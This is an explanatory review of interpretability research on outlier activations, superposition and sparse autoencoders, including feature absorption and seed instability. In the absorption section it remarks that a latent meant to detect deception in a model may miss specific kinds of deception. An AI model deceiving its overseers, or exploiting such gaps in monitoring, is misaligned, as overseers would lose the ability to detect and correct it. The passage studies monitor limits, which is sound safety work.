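Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus ran the missing experiment the next year. In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* (2024), they describe training a model with 12 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. The model developed outlier coordinates when trained with Adam but had no privileged basis when trained with SGD. This doesn't settle what happens at scale, because the model is tiny and changing the optimiser also changes how well a model learns. But it fits with work cited in *S2D* (2026), a paper on making models easier to quantise. In the cited work, excess kurtosis (kurtosis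 minus 3) rose above 100 in models trained with Adam but stayed much lower in models trained with SGD, and making Adam less adaptive reduced the outliers.

### Training without outliers

SGD isn't a practical replacement for Adam in large language models, but a newer optimiser called Muon may be. Muon factors the gradient of a whole weight matrix as *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where *U* and *V* only rotate or reflect and Σ stretches, then drops Σ to leave the step *UV*ᵀ. Rotating the gradient by *R* changes the step to *RUV*ᵀ, which is the old step rotated in the same way, so Muon treats all axes alike.

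Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, tested whether this is enough. They trained versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model, each on 100 billion tokens. Most of the Muon versions still used Adam for the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into vectors, because running Muon there is slow. Some versions replaced the per-coordinate scales in the normalisation with a single scale. Some added a learned matrix next to the embeddings to spread any outliers Adam produced there over many coordinates.

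The table gives each version's excess kurtosis and perplexity. Excess kurtosis should be 0 if the axes are arbitrary. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.

| Training | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity at 16 bits | Perplexity at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 | 11.4 | about 80,000 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | 1,575 | 11.4 | about 10,000 |
| Muon for embeddings too | 361 | 11.7 | about 800,000 |
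| Muon, Adam for embeddings, added matrix | 703 | 12.3 | 115 |
| Muon, Adam for embeddings, single scale | 67 | 11.2 | 44 |
| Muon, Adam for embeddings, both changes | 0.04 | 11.2 | 20 |

Changing the optimiser for everything except the embeddings made little difference. Removing Adam altogether cut the excess kurtosis by 80%, to 361, which is still far from zero. So Adam can't be the whole explanation, at least in this model.

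The per-coordinate scales look like a second cause of outliers. A single scale didn't help in the 2023 experiments, possibly because those models were trained with Adam. The results suggest that either Adam or the per-coordinate scales can produce outliers alone, and that fixing one does little good while the other remains. The models compared differ in size, though, and Park and colleagues didn't try a single scale with Adam. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) also cautions that the optimiser's effect has to be separated from that of the architecture changes.

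Park and colleagues also trained the model with both changes for much longer, on a trillion tokens, and the excess kurtosis stayed near zero throughout. Training took only about 2% longer than with Adam. After compression to 4 bits, the model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for an equivalent model trained with Adam.

Attention heads often put most of their attention on an unimportant token, such as the first one in the text, which lets them do almost nothing when their output isn't useful. Heads in the outlier-free model did this too, but without extreme activations. This is evidence against a rival explanation of outliers, that they are a by-product of this attention pattern. Some researchers thought so because a head needs very large negative scores to ignore all the other tokens. The pattern may still encourage outliers in models trained with Adam.

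Later results on Muon alone are modest. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found slightly lower kurtosis with Muon than with Adam on four benchmarks. On another, the Muon model degraded less under compression despite slightly higher kurtosis. Researchers can also remove outliers without changing the optimiser or the architecture. *TWEO* (2026) penalises them during training, which cut extreme values from over 10,000 to under 20 with performance comparable to ordinary training. This is further evidence that networks can work without outliers, though it does little to explain what causes them.

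### What remains of the assumption

The rotation argument still holds, and engineers rely on it. One way to compress an Adam-trained model is to rotate its activations first, which spreads out the outliers. In Park and colleagues' tests, the Adam model had a perplexity of about 14,500 after simple rounding to 4 bits, compared with 16.6 using QuaRot, a rotation-based method.

The architecture permits any choice of coordinates for the stream, but training can still favour some of them, as Caples and Neuhaus also concluded.

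Much of the work that relied on the assumption is unaffected. Multiplying one layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights gives the same result in any coordinates, because the rotations cancel. Searching for meaningful directions doesn't depend on the axes being arbitrary either. But researchers can no longer dismiss single coordinates of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues explained why outliers might align with the axes, but left open what, if anything, those outliers represent.

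A special axis does not have to be meaningful. Kurtosis measures how unevenly the activation is spread over the coordinates, and a coordinate can have very large values without representing any one concept. The directions along which individual neurons write to the residual stream may be better candidates for meaningful directions, since there is evidence that they keep their meaning across layers. Studying the coordinates themselves also requires knowing how the model was trained, because the outliers found in one model may be absent from a model trained differently.

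## Storing more concepts than there are neurons

If a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, some of the features' directions must overlap, whatever coordinates one chooses. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues set out to show that training can produce such overlaps. They used networks small enough to inspect completely and data whose features they had chosen.

### The toy model

The network squeezes a list of *n* feature values, *x*, into a smaller number *m* of dimensions and then tries to restore the list:

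*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Multiplying by *W* gives the hidden vector, to which each feature contributes its own direction (a column of *W*) times its value. Multiplying by *W*ᵀ projects the hidden vector back onto each direction. The bias *b* adds a constant to each reading before the ReLU. Training minimises the squared errors, each weighted by the importance *I*ᵢ of its feature and summed over all features and inputs:

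*L* = Σ *I*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²

Each feature is zero with probability *S*, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

In one experiment, a network had to store 20 features in 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When all the features were always active, the network stored the five most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. As the features became active less often, it stored more of them in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones. A version without the ReLU never stored features in overlapping directions, because in a linear network the interference from an extra feature always at least cancels out the benefit of storing it.

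The case of two features in one dimension shows why sparsity and the ReLU both matter. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active with probability *p*, independently of the other. The network can give the whole dimension to one feature and always output 0 for the other, for an expected squared error of *p*. It can instead represent the two as opposite directions, so that the hidden value is *x*₁ − *x*₂. The ReLU then lets it decode a positive value as the first feature and a negative value as the second. This is exact unless both features are active, in which case they cancel and the network outputs 0 for both, so the expected error is 2*p*². At *p* = 0.01, the expected error is 0.0002 with both features stored and 0.01 with only one.

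A linear readout of the same hidden value cannot explain more than half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. Researchers often test for a feature with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), who work through this example in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, warn that a poor probe score doesn't show that the feature is absent.

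Whether sharing a dimension is better than dropping the second feature also depends on the features' relative importance. If the second feature matters a tenth as much as the first, dropping it gives a loss of 0.1*p* and sharing gives a loss of 1.1*p*², so sharing is better only when *p* is below about 9%. At that threshold, the best weights jump from one arrangement to the other. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each of many combinations of importance and sparsity, and found similarly sharp boundaries between dropping the second feature, sharing the dimension, and giving the second feature the dimension to itself. They called this abrupt switch a phase change.

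### Five features in a plane

With five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, the best trained networks arranged the feature directions as a regular pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart. The overlap between two directions of length one is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for other pairs. A bias of −0.31 is just enough to cancel the overlap between neighbours. The table shows the network's output with this bias when some features are active at full strength.

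| Active features | Reading of 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a single feature is active, its output is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69 and the other outputs are zero. When two neighbours are active, each adds 0.31 to the other's output, which cancels the bias. But if features 1 and 3 are active, each gets 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, which ReLU sets to zero, while feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, gets 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31. When all five are active, their directions cancel exactly and leave the same hidden vector as an empty input, so no readout could distinguish the two inputs.

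When each feature is active 5% of the time, these failures hardly matter. About 77% of inputs are empty, 20% contain one feature and only 2% contain more. For a lone feature at full strength, the squared error is about 0.1, compared with an average of 0.6 for a network that stored two features perfectly and dropped the other three. However, the bias shrinks every lone feature and erases any weaker than 0.31. Elhage and colleagues found that their trained networks lengthened the directions to compensate.

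They also trained a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. To see how the features shared the space, they defined the dimensionality of a feature as

*D*ᵢ = ‖*W*ᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (*Ŵ*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²

where *Ŵ*ᵢ is the direction *W*ᵢ scaled to length one. A feature at right angles to all the others scores 1. One of an opposite pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = ½, and a corner of the pentagon scores ⅖. As sparsity rose, the scores didn't fall smoothly but clustered at fractions that belong to particular shapes: ¾ for tetrahedra, ⅔ for triangles, ½ for opposite pairs, ⅖ for pentagons and ⅜ for an eight-cornered solid called the square antiprism.

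Elhage and colleagues suspected that the polygons were partly a quirk of their ReLU model, and later work supports this. Shi and colleagues describe a different toy model by Scherlis and colleagues (2022), which has a quadratic objective and tends to put many features into one large shared block rather than into small polygons. In that model, sharing helps only with features whose kurtosis is above 3, the value for a bell curve. A feature that is usually zero and occasionally large easily meets this condition, so sharing depends on sparsity in both models.

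The need for a nonlinear function also depends on what training penalises. If the loss counted only the error on the one active feature and ignored false readings elsewhere, any number of directions of length one would fit in a plane with zero error and no ReLU. The toy result therefore assumes that false readings do harm. They probably do in a deep network, because later layers use them, but it is unclear how much harm a small one does. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* criticises the toy model for penalising every positive false reading, since real networks presumably learn to ignore small ones.

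### How much room there is

Five directions arranged in a pentagon already crowd a plane. In a high-dimensional space, by contrast, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. Their overlap is a sum of many small products, about half positive and half negative, and it shrinks relative to the vectors' lengths as the dimension grows.

Placing directions one at a time, with no two overlapping by more than *ε*, gives a lower bound on how many fit in *m* dimensions. Each direction rules out the part of the sphere too close to it or to its opposite, which is at most 2e^(−*mε*²/2) of the sphere. There is therefore room for another direction until at least ½e^(*mε*²/2) are in place. With *ε* = 0.1, which keeps every pair within six degrees of perpendicular, at least 11,000 directions fit in 2,000 dimensions and at least 240 million fit in 4,000.

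Small overlaps between pairs of feature directions don't guarantee that a network can read the features, because interference from several active features adds up. To make this precise, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, split the hypothesis into two claims. *Linear representation* is the familiar claim that activation vectors are sums of feature directions. *Linear accessibility* also requires a fixed linear probe for each feature that recovers its value to within some error *ε*. They asked how many dimensions *m* a layer needs for *n* features if at most *k* are active at once.

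A classical result is that, if any readout is allowed, about *k* log(*n*/*k*) dimensions are enough for *n* possible features with *k* active at once. The readout in that case is an algorithm that searches for the feature values with the smallest total size that would produce the vector. For linear probes, Garg and colleagues proved that about *k*² log *n* dimensions are enough and that at least about (*k*²/log *k*) log(*n*/*k*) are necessary. The number of possible features can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but doubling the number active at once roughly quadruples the number of dimensions required.

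The square comes from the worst case, in which all *k* active features push a reading the same way. Each may then contribute at most *ε*/*k*, and the counting argument above gives a width proportional to (*k*/*ε*)². For the lower bound, Garg and colleagues showed that if a layer is too narrow, some probe must respond by more than *ε*/*k* to at least 2*k* other features. At least *k* of those responses have the same sign, so activating only those *k* features causes an error of more than *ε* in the reading. Adding a bias and an activation function to the probe doesn't help much.

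Their work also corrects the usual picture of superposition by requiring each feature's probe, rather than its own direction, to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a dot product of 0.6, but the probe (1, −0.75) gives 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Two features can therefore have similar directions and still be read perfectly, and the direction that best detects a feature may differ from the one along which the network writes it.

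On typical inputs much less width is enough, since the interference mostly cancels. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, proved that if the directions are random and there is no other noise, a given set of *k* active features is readable with a failure probability of at most *δ* when

*m* ≥ (2*k*/*ε*²) ln(2*n*/*δ*)

For a million possible features with 50 active, an error below 0.5 (enough to tell a 1 from a 0) and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 7,600 dimensions, which is within the range of large language models. Ensuring that no set of 50 could ever fail, by making every pair of directions overlap by less than 0.01, would take about 290,000 dimensions by the counting argument. The formula assumes that which features occur together is unrelated to their directions. This isn't true of real features, because training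 may push those that often occur together apart or into the same region. Still, a lack of dimensions doesn't seem like a good argument against superposition in the residual stream.

### Storing and computing

A layer is of little use if it only preserves features and doesn't combine them into new ones. In one small experiment on computation, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with fewer neurons than inputs to output the absolute value of each input. Computing each absolute value separately takes two ReLU neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative. When inputs were sparse, the network shared neurons between features. In one pattern they traced, a neuron falsely excited an unrelated output and a second neuron suppressed that output.

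Hänni and colleagues (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues review, designed by hand a more general scheme that computes, for every pair of features, whether both are active. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the inputs and subtracts 1, so it fires only when at least two of its inputs are active. To find out whether "cat" and "sofa" are both present, the scheme averages the neurons that take input from both. Other pairs also set off some of these neurons, but the average stays close to the right answer if few features are active. The proof only shows that the scheme works for very large networks. The width it requires includes a factor of the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features, which is about 25 billion for a million features.

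There is also a limit that no clever design can avoid. A layer of width *m* has about *m*² weights. Adler and Shavit (2024), also covered in the survey, considered networks that can be set to compute any chosen list of such pairs in any order. Merely specifying a list of *N* pairs takes about *N* log *N* bits, and those bits have to fit in the weights. With a fixed number of layers and fixed precision, *N* can therefore be at most about *m*²/log *m*. Doubling the width of a layer squares the number of features it can store but only about quadruples the number it can compute. (A particular computation with a lot of regularity may need less.)

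It is less clear whether training finds such schemes. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions, because its error was lower than expected from computing 50 and ignoring the rest. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced this advantage to an unintended effect of the set-up. The network's noisy residual stream mixed the inputs, which in effect added a linear mixture of them to the outputs the network had to learn. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and vanished without it.

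The survey then describes a follow-up by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), who removed the mixing and varied the loss. Under squared error, the network computed only half of the 100 functions. When they raised errors to the fourth power, which penalizes a few large errors much more than many small ones, it computed all 100 approximately. Each function used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 functions. In every pair tested, moving one function's pattern of activity onto another function's neurons switched the output to match. These results are good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition but doesn't always do so when neurons are scarce.

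### From toy networks to language models

The clearest case of overlapping directions in a real language model is at the end, where a matrix turns the residual stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Each token has its own direction, and models commonly have many more tokens than dimensions. Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted from a toy model with strong superposition that a model's error should fall in proportion to 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of dimensions. In open language models, they measured error falling roughly in proportion to 1/*m*^0.91. As Shi and colleagues point out, this analysis treats tokens as the features and examines only the final matrix, so it provides little evidence about the earlier layers.

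Evidence from inside the network is harder to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) fitted sparse probes, which may use only a few neurons each, to several models in the Pythia family of language models. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, they found many polysemantic neurons, small combinations of which could pick out concepts cleanly. Superposition would produce this result, but so would a small number of features that don't line up with the neurons, such as the two pixels behind the three brightness neurons in the earlier example. Demonstrating superposition requires recovering more features than the layer has neurons.

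Hänni and colleagues showed that a linear readout can recover whether any two features are both active, even from suitable *random* one-layer networks. A probe can therefore detect a combination of features that the model doesn't use.

Superposition should also affect the weights. If features overlap in the residual stream, multiplying one layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights will show connections between unrelated features. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) calls such a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Interference weights would make a network hard to interpret even with a perfect list of its features. Anthropic's earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku had found many connections between features that never fired together in millions of tokens, but had no further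 evidence that these were interference. To study interference directly, Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and scored each connection by how much it affects the output and whether it helps.

Superposition should also make networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. An attacker could nudge many overlapping features at once so that their interference adds up on one reading. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found that none of 1,000 attacks succeeded on small classifiers with as many dimensions as classes, where the directions were at right angles. Results for larger networks conflict. Gorton and Lewis (2025) took their measurements to mean that more robust networks have less superposition, while Bereska and colleagues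 (2025) estimated that robust networks sometimes represent more features. Both relied on sparse autoencoders, which may explain the disagreement.

### Other sources of mixed neurons

Superposition explains polysemantic neurons by a shortage of neurons. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed that they can also arise by accident when there are enough neurons for every feature, so widening a network wouldn't necessarily eliminate them. Before training, the random starting weights may happen to make one neuron the best match for two features. Penalties that favour sparse activity, or noise during training, can then strengthen that neuron's link to both features while another neuron stays unused. The researchers called this incidental polysemanticity, and Shi and colleagues report that it appears in trained models as well as in theory.

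*superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives an example in which mixed neurons are simply a good way to do the job. A network with one ReLU layer can multiply two numbers by using the identity

*xy* = (*x* + *y*)²/4 − (*x* − *y*)²/4

and approximating each square with straight segments. Some neurons will then fire when either *x* or *y* is large, and a researcher who varies one number at a time will see neurons with two meanings. There are only two features, and the natural description of the neurons is that they track the sum and the difference.

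The post's other explanations for polysemanticity do not rely on linear features. One-layer transformers can store information nonlinearly, and mathematicians have constructed networks that pack data into the binary digits of a number, with no meaningful features. Those constructions are probably too delicate for training to produce, but a network that has to memorise a lot of random data might store it in a way that resembles them more than a sum of directions. The post does not claim to have shown any of the alternatives in a real model, and it still attributes a substantial share of polysemanticity to superposition.

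Apparent polysemanticity can also result from how it is measured. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that many words have several senses. If a neuron fires on "bank" in texts about both rivers and money, a metric that counts concepts will classify it as polysemantic, though the neuron may only be detecting the word. Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a large model.

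### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

Toy models apply the same idea to any list of activations, whether in the residual stream or in an MLP layer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that transformers probably have superposition in the residual stream but not among their MLP neurons. The claim applies to well-trained networks close to full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything.

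Linsefors gives four reasons. Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference noise. The stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, which makes sense given how many neurons write to it. A network could clean up the noise with error correction, but the drawbacks would probably outweigh the benefits. Finally, the interpretability company Goodfire found fewer active MLP subcomponents than neurons when it applied VPD, its published method for splitting a model's weights into subcomponents.

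Language models know more facts than they have neurons, but this doesn't by itself show that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. The number of facts a layer can store depends on its number of weights, which is far larger. A layer with 1,000 dimensions and 4,000 neurons has 8 million weights, and only a few of its facts need to affect the activations at any moment. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a formula, with no training, to construct MLP layers that store *F* facts in roughly *F* log *F* parameters, the best rate that information theory allows. A layer built this way may still spread each fact over many neurons.

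The designs for computing in superposition are a stronger challenge to Linsefors's argument about noise. Hänni and colleagues alternate layers that compute with layers that correct errors, which only doubles the depth, and Adler and Shavit's layers can follow one another indefinitely without errors building up. These results show that error correction is possible in principle, but not that it is worthwhile at the sizes people train. The 50-neuron network that did learn to share its neurons had one layer, no error correction and an unusual loss. The count of subcomponents is more direct evidence, but its reliability depends on how well the method finds rarely used subcomponents, which are the ones superposition would add.

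Turner and colleagues take the opposite view of MLP neurons, that each contributes to several features in a way that depends on context. Cammarata goes further than Linsefors about one network, InceptionV1, and rejects superposition as the explanation for its mixed neurons. Shone and Dunlap's results give Linsefors some indirect support. They found that a neuron in a language model adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But superposition also predicts a low figure, because sharing a neuron is useful only when the features that share it are rarely active together. A better test would be to check whether the same neuron adds unrelated concepts on *different* inputs.

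## Whether sparse autoencoders recover a network's own features

After the SoLU models, Anthropic's researchers kept trying to build networks whose neurons each had a single meaning. In some attempts they let only one neuron fire at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons still had several meanings. Bricken and colleagues explain why with a network that has one neuron, which either fires or doesn't. Suppose four inputs, A, B, C and D, are equally likely and each is followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts A's token correctly but has to split its probability among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on A and B, the network always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training to predict the next token therefore favours the neuron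 that fires on two inputs.

So the team stopped trying to change the network and instead trained a second one, a sparse autoencoder, to decompose the first network's activations. They now expected each latent in the autoencoder's dictionary, rather than each neuron, to have a single meaning.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder reads an activation vector *x* and gives each latent *i* a strength *f*ᵢ, which is zero for most latents. The decoder stores a direction *d*ᵢ for each latent and adds up the directions, multiplied by their strengths, to get a reconstruction *x*′:

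*f* = ReLU(*W*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x*′ = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Here *b* and *c* are learned constants. Training minimises

*L* = ‖*x* − *x*′‖² + *λ* Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by *λ*. Every direction has length one, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

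The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths. If a single feature is active with strength 1 and its latent has the right direction, the loss at latent strength *f* is (1 − *f*)² + *λf*, which is smallest at *f* = 1 − *λ*/2. Newer variants limit how many latents are active instead of how strong they are. TopK keeps the *k* largest strengths for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs during training, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold and leaves any strength above it unchanged.

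All of these variants build in much of what they are supposed to discover. They can only represent a vector as a sum of a few fixed directions. They also measure a reconstruction's error by its distance from the original vector, regardless of how much the error affects later layers. The encoder is also weak, because it computes each latent with one weighted sum and a cut-off. Bricken and colleagues chose a weak encoder deliberately, because a more powerful one might recover features that the network itself cannot access.

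Training a sparse autoencoder produces a dictionary of latents whether or not the network has the kind of features the method assumes, so showing that the latents are the network's own features requires separate evidence.

### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons. They collected 8 billion of its activation vectors and trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 latents, concentrating on one with 4,096.

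One latent in that dictionary fires on Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are Arabic, but they make up 81% of the tokens that activate the latent and 98% of those that activate it strongly. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers set the latent to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. This is good evidence that the network uses the latent's direction, since the autoencoder had no information about the model's predictions.

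One of the researchers also rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which, using examples from the whole range of activation strengths. The team considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater couldn't guess what the neuron represented.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a network has an ideal set of "true features", which an unlimited dictionary would recover and a small one would summarise. The following year, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues scaled the method up in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), training dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the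 activations. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers held it at ten times its maximum strength, Claude described itself as the bridge.

The largest dictionary still had gaps. Claude could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. About 65% of the dictionary's latents never fired in their sample of text.

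### Latents that split, merge and leave gaps

The smallest dictionary for the one-layer model had one latent for base64 text. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting, and it fits their view that small dictionaries summarize large ones.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes how a larger dictionary can learn combinations of a network's features instead of the features themselves. Suppose a network has six features, three for colours and three for shapes. A dictionary with six latents needs two of them to describe a blue square, but a dictionary with nine can have one for each combination of colour and shape, and so needs only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the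 nine combinations over the network's six features.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" defines a set of units as canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members can't be divided further). The paper tests completeness by moving latents between dictionaries of different sizes for GPT-2 Small. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in a dictionary half the size, including one that fires on "make sure". Adding such latents to the smaller dictionary generally improved its reconstructions, which suggests that it had left out some information entirely rather than summarizing it more coarsely.

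To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in a larger dictionary. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so whatever is specific to Einstein may lie in the remainder. The second autoencoder was also trained to favor sparse descriptions, as the first was.

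A latent can seem to have a clear meaning and still miss obvious cases, which is a more worrying problem for anyone who wants to monitor a model. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied latents that detect the first letter of a word. In a dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 2B, one latent fires on tokens that start with S, but not on "short". That token has its own latent, whose direction contains a small component of "starts with S". The component is about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much "starts with S" as the main latent would. When the researchers removed this component, switching off the "short" latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

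Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, and the sparsity penalty explains it. The token "short" always starts with S, so separate latents for the word and its first letter would both have to fire, whereas a single combined latent can represent both facts. In a toy test with four features at right angles, an autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the latent for the more general feature did not fire when the more specific one was present.

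Every dictionary tested showed absorption, including hundreds that other researchers had published. Changing the number of latents or the sparsity helped only partly. This is a serious problem for a latent meant to detect deception, because it may miss specific kinds of deception that have their own latents.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If a network had one true set of features and autoencoders found it, two training runs should find the same set. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M. Each had 32,768 latents and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The runs differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

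They paired the latents to maximize their average similarity. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Two matched directions could therefore be about 45 degrees apart, which is still very close in a high-dimensional space. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For a dictionary of about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine dictionaries trained on the Pythia layer with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight.

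Shared latents were easier to interpret on average, but many of the unshared ones also had good explanations. An interpretable latent may therefore be missing from another training run. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activation space but should not be taken as a list of the features the model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues give a more favourable account of the same problem in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared. Most latents reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none, and the average rate was about 75%. The unstable latents fired on an average of 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Removing unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even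 when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents.

Each unstable latent rarely reappeared, but together they spanned much the same region of activation space from one run to the next, so they weren't simply noise. Similarly, any two perpendicular axes in a plane describe it equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the latents from many runs and built a new dictionary from the most reproducible ones. After brief training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary dictionary.

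This suggests that much of the disagreement is about how to divide regions that the network really uses. It doesn't make individual unstable latents more trustworthy, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that good functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features. The unstable latents' small average effect is also only partly reassuring, because a latent that matters in one conversation in a million would barely change an average.

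### Random networks and random directions

Text has its own structure, so a dictionary might be readable even if the network had learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. The resulting dictionary contained many latents for single tokens, and they couldn't make much sense of the others.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran a larger version of this test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of a similar size and trained autoencoders on the activations. A language model then explained the latents and tested the explanations, much as GPT-4 had done for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the explanations' scores were close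 to those for the trained networks. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, and the scores fell to about chance.

One possible reason is that random weights preserve the structure of the input. If a vector is a sum of a few directions *d*ᵢ with strengths *f*ᵢ, multiplying it by any matrix *M* gives a sum of the directions *Md*ᵢ with the same strengths. An autoencoder can find that sum whether or not *M* does anything useful.

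The scores did not capture one difference between the dictionaries. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. In the random networks, latents mostly responded to only one or a few tokens, even in later layers. Heap and colleagues therefore criticize the scores and don't claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained networks.

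Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and put the randomness in the autoencoder. They fixed either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values, or let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from them. The restricted autoencoders nearly matched fully trained ones:

| Test on real language models | Restricted | Fully trained |
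|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of explanations | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The result is less damning than it looks, because the version that came closest overall was far from random. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, but a vector made of 0.8 parts random direction and 0.6 parts learned direction satisfies that rule. Such a vector could overlap with a given feature by up to 0.6, whereas a random direction in the 2,304-dimensional residual stream of Gemma 2 2B would typically overlap by only about 0.02. With a completely fixed decoder, explained variance was only 0.58 and the editing score was about 0.6. The detection score hardly changed, however, so a good detection score is weak evidence that a latent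 is a real feature.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% of the features and three other variants recovered 7–9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, which shows that a good reconstruction can come from the wrong directions. Real networks may be easier, because these data are very crowded, with interference on a typical reading nearly half the strength of a feature.

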